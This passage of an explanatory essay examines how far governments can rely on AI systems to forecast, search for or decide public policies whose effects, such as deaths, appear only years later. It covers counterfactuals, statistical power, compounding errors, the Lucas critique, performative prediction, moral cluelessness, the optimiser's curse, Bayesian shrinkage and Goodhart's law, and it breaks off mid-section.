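# AI systems as policymakers and the problem of judging the long-run effects of policy

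## What judging a policy by its distant effects involves

A public policy is a rule or programme that a government adopts, such as a tax, a vaccination campaign or a limit on family size. Officials now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to summarise evidence, draft legal text and simulate the consequences of proposals. *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI* (Medaglia, 2025) describes examples at every stage of policymaking, from choosing which problems to address to evaluating the result. Researchers have also built systems that search for the policy that scores best in a simulated economy. The outcomes that matter most, such as famine or the number of deaths over a decade, appear years after a decision and are hard to separate from the effects of other events in those years. How far a government should rely on an AI system for such decisions depends partly on how well anyone can tell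 what effects a decision had.

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions and draft documents. Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it try actions, scoring the results and adjusting it towards the actions that scored well. Machine-learning researchers call the resulting mapping from what the program observes to what it does a "policy", but the term "decision rule" avoids confusion with government policies.

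A government could give an AI system any of three jobs. It could ask for forecasts, such as estimates of what each of two pension schemes proposed by ministers would do. It could have the system search thousands of possible schemes and return the one with the highest score. Or it could let the system decide, so that its choice takes effect without an official's approval. An official sees a mistaken forecast alongside other advice. A mistake during a search also determines which schemes the official sees, and if the system makes the decision, its mistakes take effect directly.

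The same language model can write a forecast, compare options or, with access to a payments system, act on its own answer. Medaglia points out that such models rely on statistical patterns in their training text and are prone to fabrication, and gives the example of one that the European Parliament installed to answer questions about its archives, which misidentified the first President of the European Commission. Anyone can check that answer in a minute, but a forecast of deaths ten years ahead may take ten years to check, and even then the check is harder than it looks.

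### The history that did not happen

The effect of a public policy is the difference between what happened under it and what would have happened without it, which evaluators call the counterfactual. In the notation of EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Causal Inference*, a guide from a network of researchers who study governance, Y(1) is the outcome with the policy, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and the effect is Y(1) − Y(0). A country either adopts a policy or does not, so one of the two numbers is always missing. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and better records or faster computers do not remove it.

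Arguments about blame often go wrong by dividing an outcome among its causes, which, as EGAP explains, do not split it into shares. If people starve only where a drought coincides with a grain levy, the absence of either would have prevented every death. Each therefore caused all of the deaths, and the two "shares" add up to 200%. Totals can also mislead, because a policy that saves 12,000 people and kills 4,000 has the same net effect on deaths as one that saves 8,000 and harms nobody.

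The horizon is the time between adopting a policy and the outcome by which people judge it. Other influences also affect the outcome during that time. The UK government's evaluation guidance, the *Magenta Book* (2026), lists broader trends, coincidence, other interventions and selection bias, which arises when the people or places that receive a policy already differed from the rest.

When the outcome is death, the usual measure is excess mortality, meaning deaths above the number expected without the event or policy. It is negative for a policy that saves lives. Our World in Data's *Excess mortality during the Coronavirus pandemic (COVID-19)* calculates it as reported deaths minus expected deaths. Registrars can count reported deaths where they record them well, but expected deaths have to be estimated. Our World in Data first used the average for 2015–2019, then switched to a projection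 in September 2021 because a plain average ignores trends, such as the yearly rise in deaths in a growing and aging population. A different baseline changes the estimate of excess deaths even when the number of reported deaths stays the same.

### Forecasting the world and forecasting a difference

A state forecast predicts what the world will be like at a later date, for instance how many people will die in a country in 2036. A causal forecast predicts the difference a given action will make, for instance how many fewer will die in 2036 if the government subsidises food. David Rhys Bernard drew this distinction in a research funding request on Manifund, *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, and noted that most research on forecasting concerns states. A good record at state forecasts is therefore weak evidence of skill at causal ones.

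Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, illustrate the difference with rain. Someone who sees clouds and wonders whether to carry an umbrella needs only the chance of rain, since umbrellas do not change the weather. Someone who considers paying for a rain dance in a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. If X is the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff, the gain from a small change in the decision is

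dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

The first term is the direct value of the decision, which depends on how much rain falls, so estimating it requires a state forecast. The last factor, ∂Y/∂X, is the causal effect of the decision on the rain, which is zero for the umbrella. The first term is zero for the rain dance, so the dance has value only if it changes the rain.

Some government decisions are like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, in that they require only a good prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues examined hip and knee replacements under Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. The operation is painful and its benefits take months to arrive, so it is futile for a patient who will soon die of something else. They trained a model on past insurance claims to predict such deaths, without needing to know their causes. They estimated that giving the places of the riskiest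 tenth of patients to other eligible people would avert 10,512 futile operations. Most of the policies that people judge by deaths a decade later are more like the rain dance, because choosing them requires knowing whether the policy changes the outcome. A model could predict the number of deaths in 2036 to the nearest thousand without showing how many a food subsidy would prevent.

### A worked example

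A hypothetical country of 10 million people has 80,000 deaths a year, or 8 per 1,000 inhabitants. Its government adopts a health policy that cuts deaths by exactly 1%. This prevents 800 deaths a year and 8,000 in ten years.

The number of deaths also changes for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as a hard influenza season or a heatwave. Statisticians call this variation noise and measure it by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a value from the average. When values follow a bell curve, about two thirds lie within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two. Suppose that the standard deviation here is 3% of yearly deaths, or 2,400, and that one year's shock does not affect the next year's.

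Over ten years the good and bad years partly cancel, so the noise in the total grows with the square root of the number of years, to 2,400 × √10, or about 7,600 deaths. To look for the effect, an analyst compares the decade after the policy with the decade before. Both decades are equally noisy, so the noise in the difference is √(7,600² + 7,600²), or about 10,700 deaths, which is more than the 8,000 lives saved.

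If the bell curve holds, deaths will be higher in the decade after the policy than in the decade before about 23% of the time, even though the policy prevented deaths every year. Suppose the government asks for the customary standard of proof, a difference so large that chance alone would produce it less than once in twenty tries. The difference would then have to exceed 21,000 deaths, more than two and a half times the number the policy actually prevented. It would meet this standard about 11% of the time, and the estimate published in those cases would greatly exaggerate the policy's effect.

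Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real effect statistical power. The convention, as Black, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2019), in *Simulated Power Analyses for Observational Studies*, describe it, is to ask for 80%, which requires an effect about 2.8 times as large as the noise in the estimate. They also cite a survey that put the median power of economic research at 18%. The invented country's prospects depend heavily on how much its deaths fluctuate:

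| Yearly noise | Noise when comparing two decades | 8,000 lives as a multiple of that noise | Years needed before and after the policy for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (800 deaths) | 3,600 | 2.2 | 16 |
| 2% (1,600 deaths) | 7,200 | 1.1 | 63 |
| 3% (2,400 deaths) | 10,700 | 0.75 | 141 |

Even the calm country in the top row needs 16 years on each side. These figures are also underestimates, because real shocks, such as a long recession, persist from one year to the next and cancel out less. Trends are a bigger problem. If ageing raised expected deaths by 1% a year, the second decade would have over 80,000 more deaths than the first for that reason alone. That is ten times as many as the policy prevented, and averaging over more years would not remove the difference.

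### Why national policies offer few comparisons

Comparison between places solves much of this. Suppose the government had instead chosen half of 200 similar districts by lottery and applied the policy there. If influenza and recessions hit both halves equally, the shocks drop out when the analyst subtracts one half from the other. The remaining variation comes from chance in individual deaths and has a standard deviation of roughly 900 over ten years, compared with the 4,000 deaths prevented in the districts with the policy. Real districts have shocks of their own, so the gain from comparing them would be smaller. The lottery matters as much as the number of districts. No one can observe how a single district would have fared under the other choice, but, as EGAP explains, random assignment gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect even when the two groups do not match exactly.

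The UK government advises evaluators that comparing people or places affected by a policy with those not affected is more feasible when the policy starts in phases, when officials can allocate it at random or by a cut-off score, and when a large effect appears quickly. It is less feasible when the policy launches nationwide all at once, when the effect is small or builds up gradually, and when many other factors lie between the policy and the outcome. A national pension reform meets almost none of the favourable conditions. Governments can stagger a launch, but the comparison lasts only until the last district joins, so measuring a ten-year effect this way means making some districts wait ten years. People and businesses also move between districts, so a policy in one can affect others, and a central bank cannot set a separate interest rate for half the country's towns.

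The United States came unusually close to a useful comparison when only some states extended Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, under the Affordable Care Act. Black and colleagues tested whether state and county death records could reveal an effect on people aged 55 to 64. They took real records from before the extension, picked states at random, lowered the deaths there by a known amount and counted how often standard methods found the drop. The methods reliably detected only falls in mortality of at least 2%. When the true fall was 1.53%, one of the designs that compared states found it only about half the time. These methods would probably have missed the effect of the invented country's 1% policy too, even with dozens of states to compare.

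The records were part of the problem. Black and colleagues calculated that data linking each person's insurance to their death would make it possible to detect much smaller effects, and they note that other researchers with individual records had found that insurance lowers mortality. They also caution against dismissing weak studies altogether, since several with different data and designs may together be better evidence than one strong study. Noise of this kind makes a single national comparison nearly worthless, but it doesn't mean that nobody can learn anything about the effects of policy.

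Knowing how a policy works also helps evaluators judge its effects. The UK government observes that if a village gets a water supply, evaluators can credit the project with the time households save on fetching water, without needing a comparison group. Likewise, if trials have established how well a vaccine prevents a disease and doctors know how many people the disease kills, an analyst can estimate the deaths averted without finding them in the national total. Inferences through long causal chains are less reliable. EGAP explains that a policy may raise incomes on average, and higher incomes may lengthen lives on average, without the policy lengthening lives, because the people whose incomes rose are not the people who would live longer with more income. Evaluators can test each link against evidence, but the UK government notes that the common methods for doing so do not give precise estimates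 of the size of an effect.

### What a ten-year wait costs

Judging a policy over ten years also means that a harmful one may stay in force that long. If the invented policy raised deaths by 1% instead of lowering them, 8,000 people would have died of it by the time the decade's figures were complete. There would still be about a 23% chance that deaths were lower than in the previous decade, which would make the policy look like a success. A policy that raised deaths by 10% would come to light sooner if officials counted the dead honestly, because it would add 8,000 deaths in its first year, more than three times the usual fluctuation. The harms that last longest are those that are modest in any one year or that build up slowly.

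The UK government asks evaluators for more statistical power where a policy is expensive, hard to reverse or likely to do harm. Evaluators studying one country with one history can't get that power by enlarging the sample. While they wait for a policy's long-run effects, analysts can study similar policies from the past, which helps to the extent that the past resembles the present.

Waiting slows learning as well. A government that tries one policy at a time and judges each by its ten-year results can learn from only five policies in fifty years, and the country changes between them. That is far too few for reinforcement learning, which depends on repeated trials, often many thousands of them. Developers who want to apply it to public policy therefore train the system in a simulator, a computer model of an economy, epidemic or population that runs through a decade in seconds, or they score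 it on an early measurement that stands in for the distant outcome.

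## Why the distant effects of a policy are hard to predict

A simulator predicts a policy's effects over ten years so that nobody has to wait to observe them, and an early measurement helps only if someone can predict the distant outcome from it. Such predictions fail for several unrelated reasons. Small errors grow over time, people change their behaviour in response to a policy and sometimes in response to a forecast, and other events change the conditions in which the policy operates. Some philosophers also doubt that anyone can weigh an action's most distant consequences at all.

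### Small errors that grow

Harvests, incomes and infections build on the previous year's level, so an error in the assumed growth rate compounds. If harvests grow by 2% a year and a model assumes 3%, its forecast will be about 1% too high after one year and about 10% too high after ten, because (1.03 ÷ 1.02)^10 is about 1.10.

A similar mistake about an infectious disease can lead analysts to forecast a decline when cases will rise. If 10,000 people catch a slow-spreading disease this year, analysts who believe that cases are falling by 5% a year will forecast about 6,000 new cases in ten years' time. If cases are actually rising by 5% a year, there will be about 16,300. One year of patchy reporting could easily hide the difference between the two rates.

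How fast an error grows depends on its source. The table compares three hypothetical harvest forecasts, each typically off by 1% after the first year.

| Source of the error | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shocks, each with a lasting effect on the harvest | 1% | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| A constant growth rate that the analyst misjudged by one point | 1% | 5% | 10% |
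| A growth rate that itself shifts at random every year | 1% | 7.4% | 20% |

Random shocks partly cancel, but an error in estimating a constant rate repeats in the same direction every year. When the rate itself drifts, an early shift affects every later year.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that the relationships in the large statistical models of the US economy seemed to drift over time. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations, adjusted them by the size of recent errors and rarely used the available data from before 1947. These practices would make little sense if the relationships were constant. Frequent correction made the models good at predicting the near future, but Lucas pointed out that their long-run errors could still be unlimited.

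Not every error compounds in this way. An epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, and a grain shortage raises prices, which encourages planting. Errors shared by the forecasts with and without the policy also largely cancel when an analyst subtracts one from the other. If a policy adds 0.1 percentage points to yearly growth, harvests after ten years will be about 1% higher than they would have been without it, whether the underlying growth rate is 2% or 3%. Mistaking one rate for the other would make the harvest forecast about 10% wrong but barely change the estimate of the policy's percentage effect.

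Errors about the policy's own effect do not cancel. Suppose a fertiliser programme raises the first year's harvest by 1%. If it gave harvests a lasting one-off lift, the gain is still 1% after ten years, but if it added a percentage point to yearly growth, the gain is about 10%. The first year's figures fit either case. An AI system that searches for the highest ten-year score will tend to favour programmes whose one-off gains are wrongly modelled as growth, an example of the optimiser's curse.

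### When people respond to the policy

The main argument of Lucas's paper, which economists call the Lucas critique, would apply even to a model that described the past perfectly. A statistical model of an economy summarises how people choose, such as how much farmers plant and how much families save. These choices depend on what people expect, including what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes their expectations and therefore their choices, so relationships that held under the old policy may not hold under the new one.

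Suppose a government wants to hold the price of grain 20% below its usual level so that poor families can afford more. Its analysts have thirty years of records, all from years without a price ceiling. In those years the price fell only after unusually good harvests. Poor families ate more when grain was cheap, and farmers planted as much as ever the following spring because they expected the price to recover. A model trained on these records will predict that the ceiling gives the poor more food and doesn't change planting. But once the ceiling is law, farmers expect next year's price to be low too, and they move land to other crops. If they plant 10% less, the poor may end up with less grain than before. Another thirty years of records without a ceiling would have made the analysts more confident in the wrong prediction.

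Lucas gave an example where the standard method erred in the opposite direction. An investment tax credit refunds part of the price of a new machine, and governments have used it to stimulate the economy in a slump. The leading estimates treated every credit as permanent. Lucas assumed that capital costs a firm 14% a year and that machines wear out at 15% a year. A permanent credit of $100 on a $1,000 machine would then lower the cost of using it for a year by only $29, because the credit also reduces the machine's resale value next year. A one-year credit would save the firm $114, because the used machine regains its full value when the credit ends.

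Firms also hold back in the years without a credit if they think it may return. If the credit has a one-in-five chance of returning each year, waiting is worth another $17. The total change when the credit arrives is $131, about 4.5 times the $29 the standard method would use. Lucas cautioned that the ratio would probably be somewhat smaller if firms took longer to adjust, but he thought the true stimulus might be several times the published estimate.

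Inflation was the case that prompted the paper. The models of the time implied that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting higher inflation. Lucas described an economy in which sellers see the price of their own goods but not the general price level. When prices rise faster than they expected, they mistake part of the rise for extra demand for their goods, and they produce more:

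output = normal output + h × (actual price level − expected price level)

Here h measures how strongly sellers respond. Records from a period of steady inflation would show output rising with prices. If the government then permanently raised inflation, sellers would come to expect it, the bracket would shrink back to its old size and the extra output would disappear. According to Lucas, the models had roughly forecast the start of the inflation then under way but missed its later worsening.

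Lucas also proposed that analysts treat a policy as a rule that the government follows, and study how behaviour changed when past governments changed their rules. He thought they could predict with some accuracy how people would respond to a stable and well-understood rule, but not how they would respond to a series of unannounced decisions. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* was an early attempt to fix the problem, and reran two existing models of the US economy with expectations that adjusted to each policy.

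Economists disagree about whether such repairs are consistent. Herschel Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports an argument by three other economists that Lucas's strategy is open to his own critique, because people may foresee a change of rule as they would any other event. Grossman's answer was to model the government's choices too. Some builders of simulated economies claim to meet the critique by letting simulated people relearn their behaviour under each policy, which helps to the extent that real people would relearn in the same way.

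The Lucas critique matters most where a policy works through expectations. A vaccine, by contrast, protects a child whatever the parents expect, although they may take fewer precautions afterwards. Lucas thought the problem was only occasionally important for short-term forecasting but fundamental for comparing policies, even when a model had forecast well.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

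A forecast can change the outcome too, if people act on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that estimates that an applicant is likely to default on a loan. The bank charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, which makes default more likely. Other forecasts help prevent what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors predict an illness in order to prevent it. If a famine warning brings in enough food to prevent the famine, the warning will look like a false alarm.

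Perdomo and colleagues call such predictions performative, and they define a kind of prediction that remains right after people have acted on it. A prediction model is performatively stable if no other model in its class would predict better in the conditions that its own use brings about. Let θ stand for the model's settings, and D(θ) for the pattern of cases and outcomes that results when people act on its predictions. Let ℓ(Z; θ) be the loss, a penalty for the model's error on a case Z. The settings θ* are performatively stable if

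θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

E is the average over cases, and "argmin" means the settings that make this average smallest. The same θ* appears on both sides, so a developer who retrained the model on data produced by its own use would get the same model back.

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. In a made-up example, a district has an 80% chance of famine if no warning is published. Relief agencies send food in proportion to the published forecast, so the true chance is 80% minus 0.6 times the forecast. Publishing 80% lowers the true chance to 32%. If the forecaster then publishes 32%, the agencies send less food and the true chance rises to about 61%. Publishing 61% lowers it to about 44%. The corrections keep shrinking, and the forecast settles at 50%, where it matches the true chance. If each additional point in the forecast lowered the true chance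 by more than one point, the swings would grow instead. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model when a small change in the model has a small enough effect on outcomes and the loss function meets certain mathematical conditions. Without those conditions, it may never settle.

The stable forecast is accurate, but the district had less famine when the forecaster published the exaggerated forecast of 80%. Agencies that noticed the exaggeration would presumably discount later warnings, so a forecaster could not rely on exaggeration for long.

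Stability does not guarantee the best score for accuracy either. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and their arithmetic also fits the bank. If the bank's estimates had no influence, 70% of applicants with a poor payment record would default. Each percentage point by which the bank's estimate exceeds 50% raises that rate by a fifth of a point. An estimate of 75% is stable, because 75% of these applicants then default. An estimate of 83% is wrong, because only 77% then default, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 compared with 0.188) because it makes the outcomes more predictable. Anyone who rewards a forecasting system for accuracy alone may therefore reward it for making people's lives more predictable, even when more of them default as a result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) adds that a stable model can be arbitrarily far from the best-scoring one, and that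 retraining can converge on the worst.

Accurate forecasting is still possible. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors whose predictions a computer could not feasibly tell apart from the real results, even though the predictions influence those results. A forecaster can also make a conditional forecast, such as that famine is 80% likely if no food arrives. This gives relief agencies the information they need, but if food does arrive, nobody can check the forecast against the outcome.

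The mathematics of retraining is less useful when a policy's effects take a decade to appear, because each correction would have to wait ten years for its outcome. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that a model has the same effects whenever it is used, which is unlikely to be true over such a long period.

### Other policies and changing conditions

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the shift in the data as a response to the use of the model. Conditions also change for reasons unrelated to any forecast, and a policy's effect often depends on those conditions. A fertiliser subsidy may raise incomes where farmers can truck their surplus to a town, but do nothing where the roads wash out every spring. If the conditions include twenty other policies, each of which can be in force or not, there are 2^20 combinations, or about a million. Two hundred countries over a century provide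 20,000 country-years, so they can have tried at most 2% of the combinations.

This matters less if the effects of policies mostly add up, because twenty separate estimates would be enough. How often large interactions occur is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between fields. In *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, a report of a US workshop, Hager, Drobnis and colleagues (2017) give the example of a dam. It affects river species and farming, may flood cultural and religious sites, and alters the movement of sediment, which can spread pollutants. They judged that the AI of the time could not handle a problem of that breadth.

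Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that a regulation changes the system it enters. Firms move the regulated activity to places where fewer people are watching, so harm falls where officials measure it and rises elsewhere. Some of the largest effects may appear long after the rule and may be irreversible. Paz's argument concerns AI regulation and is conceptual, without measurements. Paz identifies a way an evaluation can mislead but doesn't establish how often this happens.

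Drift also makes old evidence less useful. Hager and colleagues observed that ecological models generally assume a steady climate and steady land use, though both are changing. With moderate noise, the hypothetical country of the previous section needed 63 years of records both before and after its policy. Medicine, diets and the age of the population all change over such a period. If the relevance of a year's data halves with every ten years of age, all of recorded history carries only as much weight as 15 years of fully relevant data, so a longer record can only partly make up for noise.

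One response to drift is to keep adjusting. Most traffic lights follow fixed plans that engineers tuned to average conditions at one time and that soon become outdated. Hager and colleagues describe Surtrac, a system from Carnegie Mellon University that senses approaching traffic and divides the green time accordingly. In its first deployment, in Pittsburgh, it cut travel times by 25% and waiting times by more than 40%. Surtrac can keep adjusting because the result of each decision is visible almost at once. Officials can also adjust a pension scheme every year, but they would have to rely on early signs whose link with the distant outcome may itself have drifted.

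### Consequences that nobody can foresee

The philosopher James Lenman made a more radical argument in his 2000 paper *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*. Consequentialism is the view that an action's consequences determine whether it is right. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, his premises are that actions which affect who is born plausibly have massive effects that we cannot work out, and that many important actions and a great many trivial ones help to determine who is born. If so, the foreseeable consequences of these actions are a tiny part of the total.

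Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), explains why even trivial actions have distant effects that are hard to predict. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, and a delay of seconds at conception would almost certainly produce a different child. That child's life, and the lives of all its descendants, result from the act. A national food subsidy changes the daily routine of millions, so within a generation it would probably change the identity of almost everyone born in the country.

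According to an older reply, the effects of an action fade with distance, like ripples on a pond. Greaves rejects this because the number of people whose identity depends on the act grows from one generation to the next. She also denies that good and bad remote effects will actually cancel out. If each of n independent effects is worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, the typical size of their sum is about √(2n/π), which is 80 for 10,000 effects and 800 for a million. As effects accumulate, this typical size soon exceeds any modest benefit that someone could have foreseen.

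Greaves's own reply is that such effects cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator two centuries later, there is an equally plausible story in which failing to help does so. Suppose that a subsidy will foreseeably save 8,000 lives, and that its remote effects are equally likely to save or to cost another million. The chance that the subsidy saves lives overall is only 50%, but the expected number of lives saved is

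8,000 + ½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000,000 = 8,000

A government that maximises expected lives can therefore ignore remote effects of this kind.

The reply relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Lenman objected that the principle is false, and in its general form it does lead to contradictions. Someone who knows nothing about a book's colour could give red a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not, or one tenth, because there are ten colours. Greaves accepts that the general principle fails but argues that some restricted version must be true, since medical statistics and everyday reasoning both depend on one. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, concedes that nobody can defend the principle independently but holds that giving it up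 would mean giving up practical rationality altogether.

Greaves calls these cases simple cluelessness and considers them harmless. Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one option would tend to be much better, specific reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. Preventing those deaths also changes the size of the population, both directly and by affecting how many children families choose to have, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Unlike the stories about the dictator, these arguments are not symmetrical, so indifference gives no reason to treat them as equally strong.

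Greaves notes that large government decisions, such as whether to raise taxes for education or healthcare, have the same structure. With the food subsidy, better-fed children may earn more as adults, but the cost may crowd out spending on clinics. Under one reasonable set of probabilities, the expected indirect effect might be 30,000 lives saved, and under another, 20,000 lives lost. Including the 8,000 foreseeable lives saved, the expected total is either 38,000 saved or 12,000 lost.

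Philosophers disagree about what to do in such cases. A permissive rule forbids an option only if some alternative is better under every reasonable set of probabilities, so the government may adopt the subsidy or reject it. A stricter rule forbids an option if some alternative is better under even one reasonable set, which here would forbid both adopting the subsidy and rejecting it. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that a permissive rule of this sort is in tension with many of the rankings of causes proposed by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their resources. Greaves also considers the orthodox answer, which is to settle on one set of probabilities and act on it.

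*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than she believes. Greaves is unsure how serious the problem is. People face the same kind of problem when they choose a job or a degree course, and most of them choose without despair.

The argument is weaker for a government that judges a policy by deaths over ten years, because most of the remote effects come later. Such a government has made a value judgement to leave later generations out of the count. Even within the ten years, complex cluelessness remains whenever side effects are large and the reasons for expecting them conflict.

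### What more data or computing power could change

More data would reduce the error in estimating any rate that stays constant, and four times as many comparable observations would roughly halve it. Faster computers allow analysts to run a model thousands of times with different plausible rates and publish the full range of results. This is more honest than publishing a single number, but it does not narrow the range. Trials that give some villages fertiliser, others better roads and others both can measure a particular interaction, but it would not be possible to run trials for a million interactions.

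Predicting how people will respond to a new policy requires data from somewhere that has tried it. Another century of records from before the grain ceiling would not help, but a few years of records from a neighbouring country that had imposed one might. If no country has tried the policy, a computer can only work out what follows from its programmers' assumptions about how farmers would respond. Forecasters can learn how people react to forecasts by publishing them and watching, but they must wait ten years to see a ten-year outcome, however fast their computers are.

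Forecasters cannot learn about future drift from any archive. In the third row of the table, even a forecaster who knew this year's growth rate exactly would typically be 20% wrong after ten years, because the shifts that cause the error have not happened yet.

Research can settle part of the dispute over bednets, such as whether parents have fewer children when more children survive. But whether a larger population is better is partly a question of value, so data alone cannot answer it.

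## How searching for the best policy magnifies errors

When a system scores thousands of pension schemes in a simulator and returns the top scorer, that scheme may be good, or the simulator may have overestimated it. An optimiser is any person, procedure or AI system that searches many options for the highest score, and the more options it searches, the more overestimates it comes across.

Suppose a fault in a simulator adds 50,000 to the estimated number of lives saved for one scheme in every 10,000. An official who asks about a single scheme will almost certainly not encounter the fault, which adds only five lives to the average error. An AI system that scores 100,000 schemes will encounter it about ten times, and one of those ten schemes will get the highest score.

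*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes errors that look small on tested examples from errors with a known limit across every available option. Searching is fairly safe when there is such a limit. Suppose no estimate of the lives a scheme would save is off by more than 500. The scheme with the highest estimate may be overestimated by up to 500 lives and the truly best scheme underestimated by up to 500, so choosing the former saves at most 1,000 fewer lives. Testing a sample of ordinary schemes cannot establish such a limit, because a search returns unusual ones.

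### The optimiser's curse

Random errors alone can mislead a search for the best policy. Suppose analysts estimate how many lives each of 100 policies would save over ten years, but none has any effect. The errors in their estimates are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2,000 lives. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking policy will appear to save about 5,000 lives.

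Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, gave this effect its name. It follows from a short argument. Let T be a policy's true effect and E its estimated effect. Let w be the winner, meaning the policy with the highest estimate, and b the policy that is truly best. Then

E(w) − T(w) ≥ E(w) − T(b) ≥ E(b) − T(b)

The first step holds because no policy has a larger true effect than b, and the second because no policy has a higher estimate than w. If the estimate for b is right on average, the right-hand side averages zero, so the overestimate for w averages at least zero. It averages more than zero whenever errors can give a worse policy the highest estimate.

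The curse weakens when the options differ clearly. In Smith and Winkler's example of three options, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error if all three are equally good. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, and the average overestimate falls to 0.54. The original paper gave this last figure as 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) revised it in *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* after finding an error in their simulation. For policies 2,000 lives apart and errors with a standard deviation of 2,000 lives, the average overestimate is about 1,100 lives.

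Now suppose that some of the 100 policies work and others do harm, so that their true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1,000 lives. The estimates vary because of both the true differences and the errors, so their standard deviation is √(1,000² + 2,000²), or about 2,236. The winner appears to save 2.5 times that, about 5,600 lives. Only a fifth of the variance (1,000² ÷ 2,236²) comes from real differences, so on average a fifth of the winner's apparent effect, about 1,100 lives, is real.

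| Policies searched | Lives the winner appears to save | Lives it saves on average | Lives the truly best policy would save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,400 | 700 | 1,500 |
| 100 | 5,600 | 1,100 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 7,200 | 1,400 | 3,200 |
| 10,000 | 8,600 | 1,700 | 3,900 |

Searching still helps in this example, since a policy picked at random would save nobody on average. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, says the curse is excessive optimism about the chosen option, and that the choice itself need not be bad. The optimism causes harm when a government relies on the estimate. If it closes clinics that save 3,000 lives to fund a policy that appears to save 5,600, it loses about 1,900 lives on average.

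The post also describes plans that branch, where the best action depends on circumstances that nobody yet knows. Analysts who assume the best-looking action at each branch, and then average over the branches, will overestimate the value of the whole plan. In a ten-year plan, this bias can add up every year. If the plan involves a yearly choice between two equally good measures, each estimated with an error of 500 lives, picking the better-looking one overstates the benefit by about 280 lives a year, or 2,800 over the decade.

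### Shrinking the winner's estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian, which means that it combines the evidence with a prior, a statement of what someone believed before seeing the evidence. If m is the average true effect of policies of this sort, s the standard deviation of their true effects and e the standard deviation of the error, then

corrected estimate = m + [s² ÷ (s² + e²)] × (estimate − m)

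In the example m is 0, s is 1,000 and e is 2,000, so the fraction is one fifth and the winner's estimate of 5,600 lives shrinks to about 1,100. That is the average true effect of all policies with an estimate of 5,600, whether or not they had the highest estimate in a search. The 99 lower estimates give no further reason to reduce this one, so the search adds no bias to the corrected figure.

Shrinkage can also change which policy ranks first. Suppose a well-tested vaccine programme is estimated to save 2,000 lives, with an error of 500, and an untried tax reform is estimated to save 6,000, with an error of 3,000. With the same prior, the vaccine estimate shrinks by a fifth to 1,600, while the reform estimate shrinks by nine tenths to 600. Without this correction, a search favours the policies analysts understand least, which are often those with distant effects, because errors tend to grow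 with the horizon.

The correction depends on an accurate prior. If analysts believe that true effects have a standard deviation of 2,000 lives when it is really 1,000, they will shrink the winner's estimate by half and predict 2,800 lives, more than twice the true average. They could instead infer the spread of true effects by subtracting the variance of the error from the variance of the estimates, but the result is then sensitive to the error they assume. If they put the standard deviation of the error at 1,800 lives when it is 2,000, they will infer a spread of about 1,330 and predict almost 2,000 lives, which is roughly 75% too high even though their assumption was only 10% too low.

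The shape of the prior matters as well. A bell curve treats errors of 50,000 lives as practically impossible, so it shrinks the faulty simulator's scores far too little. Shrinking a faulty score of 53,000 by four fifths leaves 10,600, which is still the highest on the list. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proposes a more flexible model that shrinks the estimates from different experiments by different amounts. Analysts still need to know whether very large estimates usually come from very good policies or from very large mistakes. They can consult many past trials for vaccines, but any prior for a tax that no country has tried is largely a guess.

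A new estimate that played no part in the selection avoids the bias without needing a prior. If an independent team studied the winning policy, its estimate would average 1,100 lives. But a second simulator built from the same records and assumptions may repeat the first one's errors, and a new trial would take ten years.

### Goodhart's law and the counting of deaths

When the outcome is ten years away, a search for the best policy often has to use a proxy, a quantity that people can measure early and use in place of the outcome. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone makes it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which optimisation can break the relationship between a goal and its proxy. A health ministry that wants fewer people to die might judge its programmes by a proxy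 such as the number of registered deaths.

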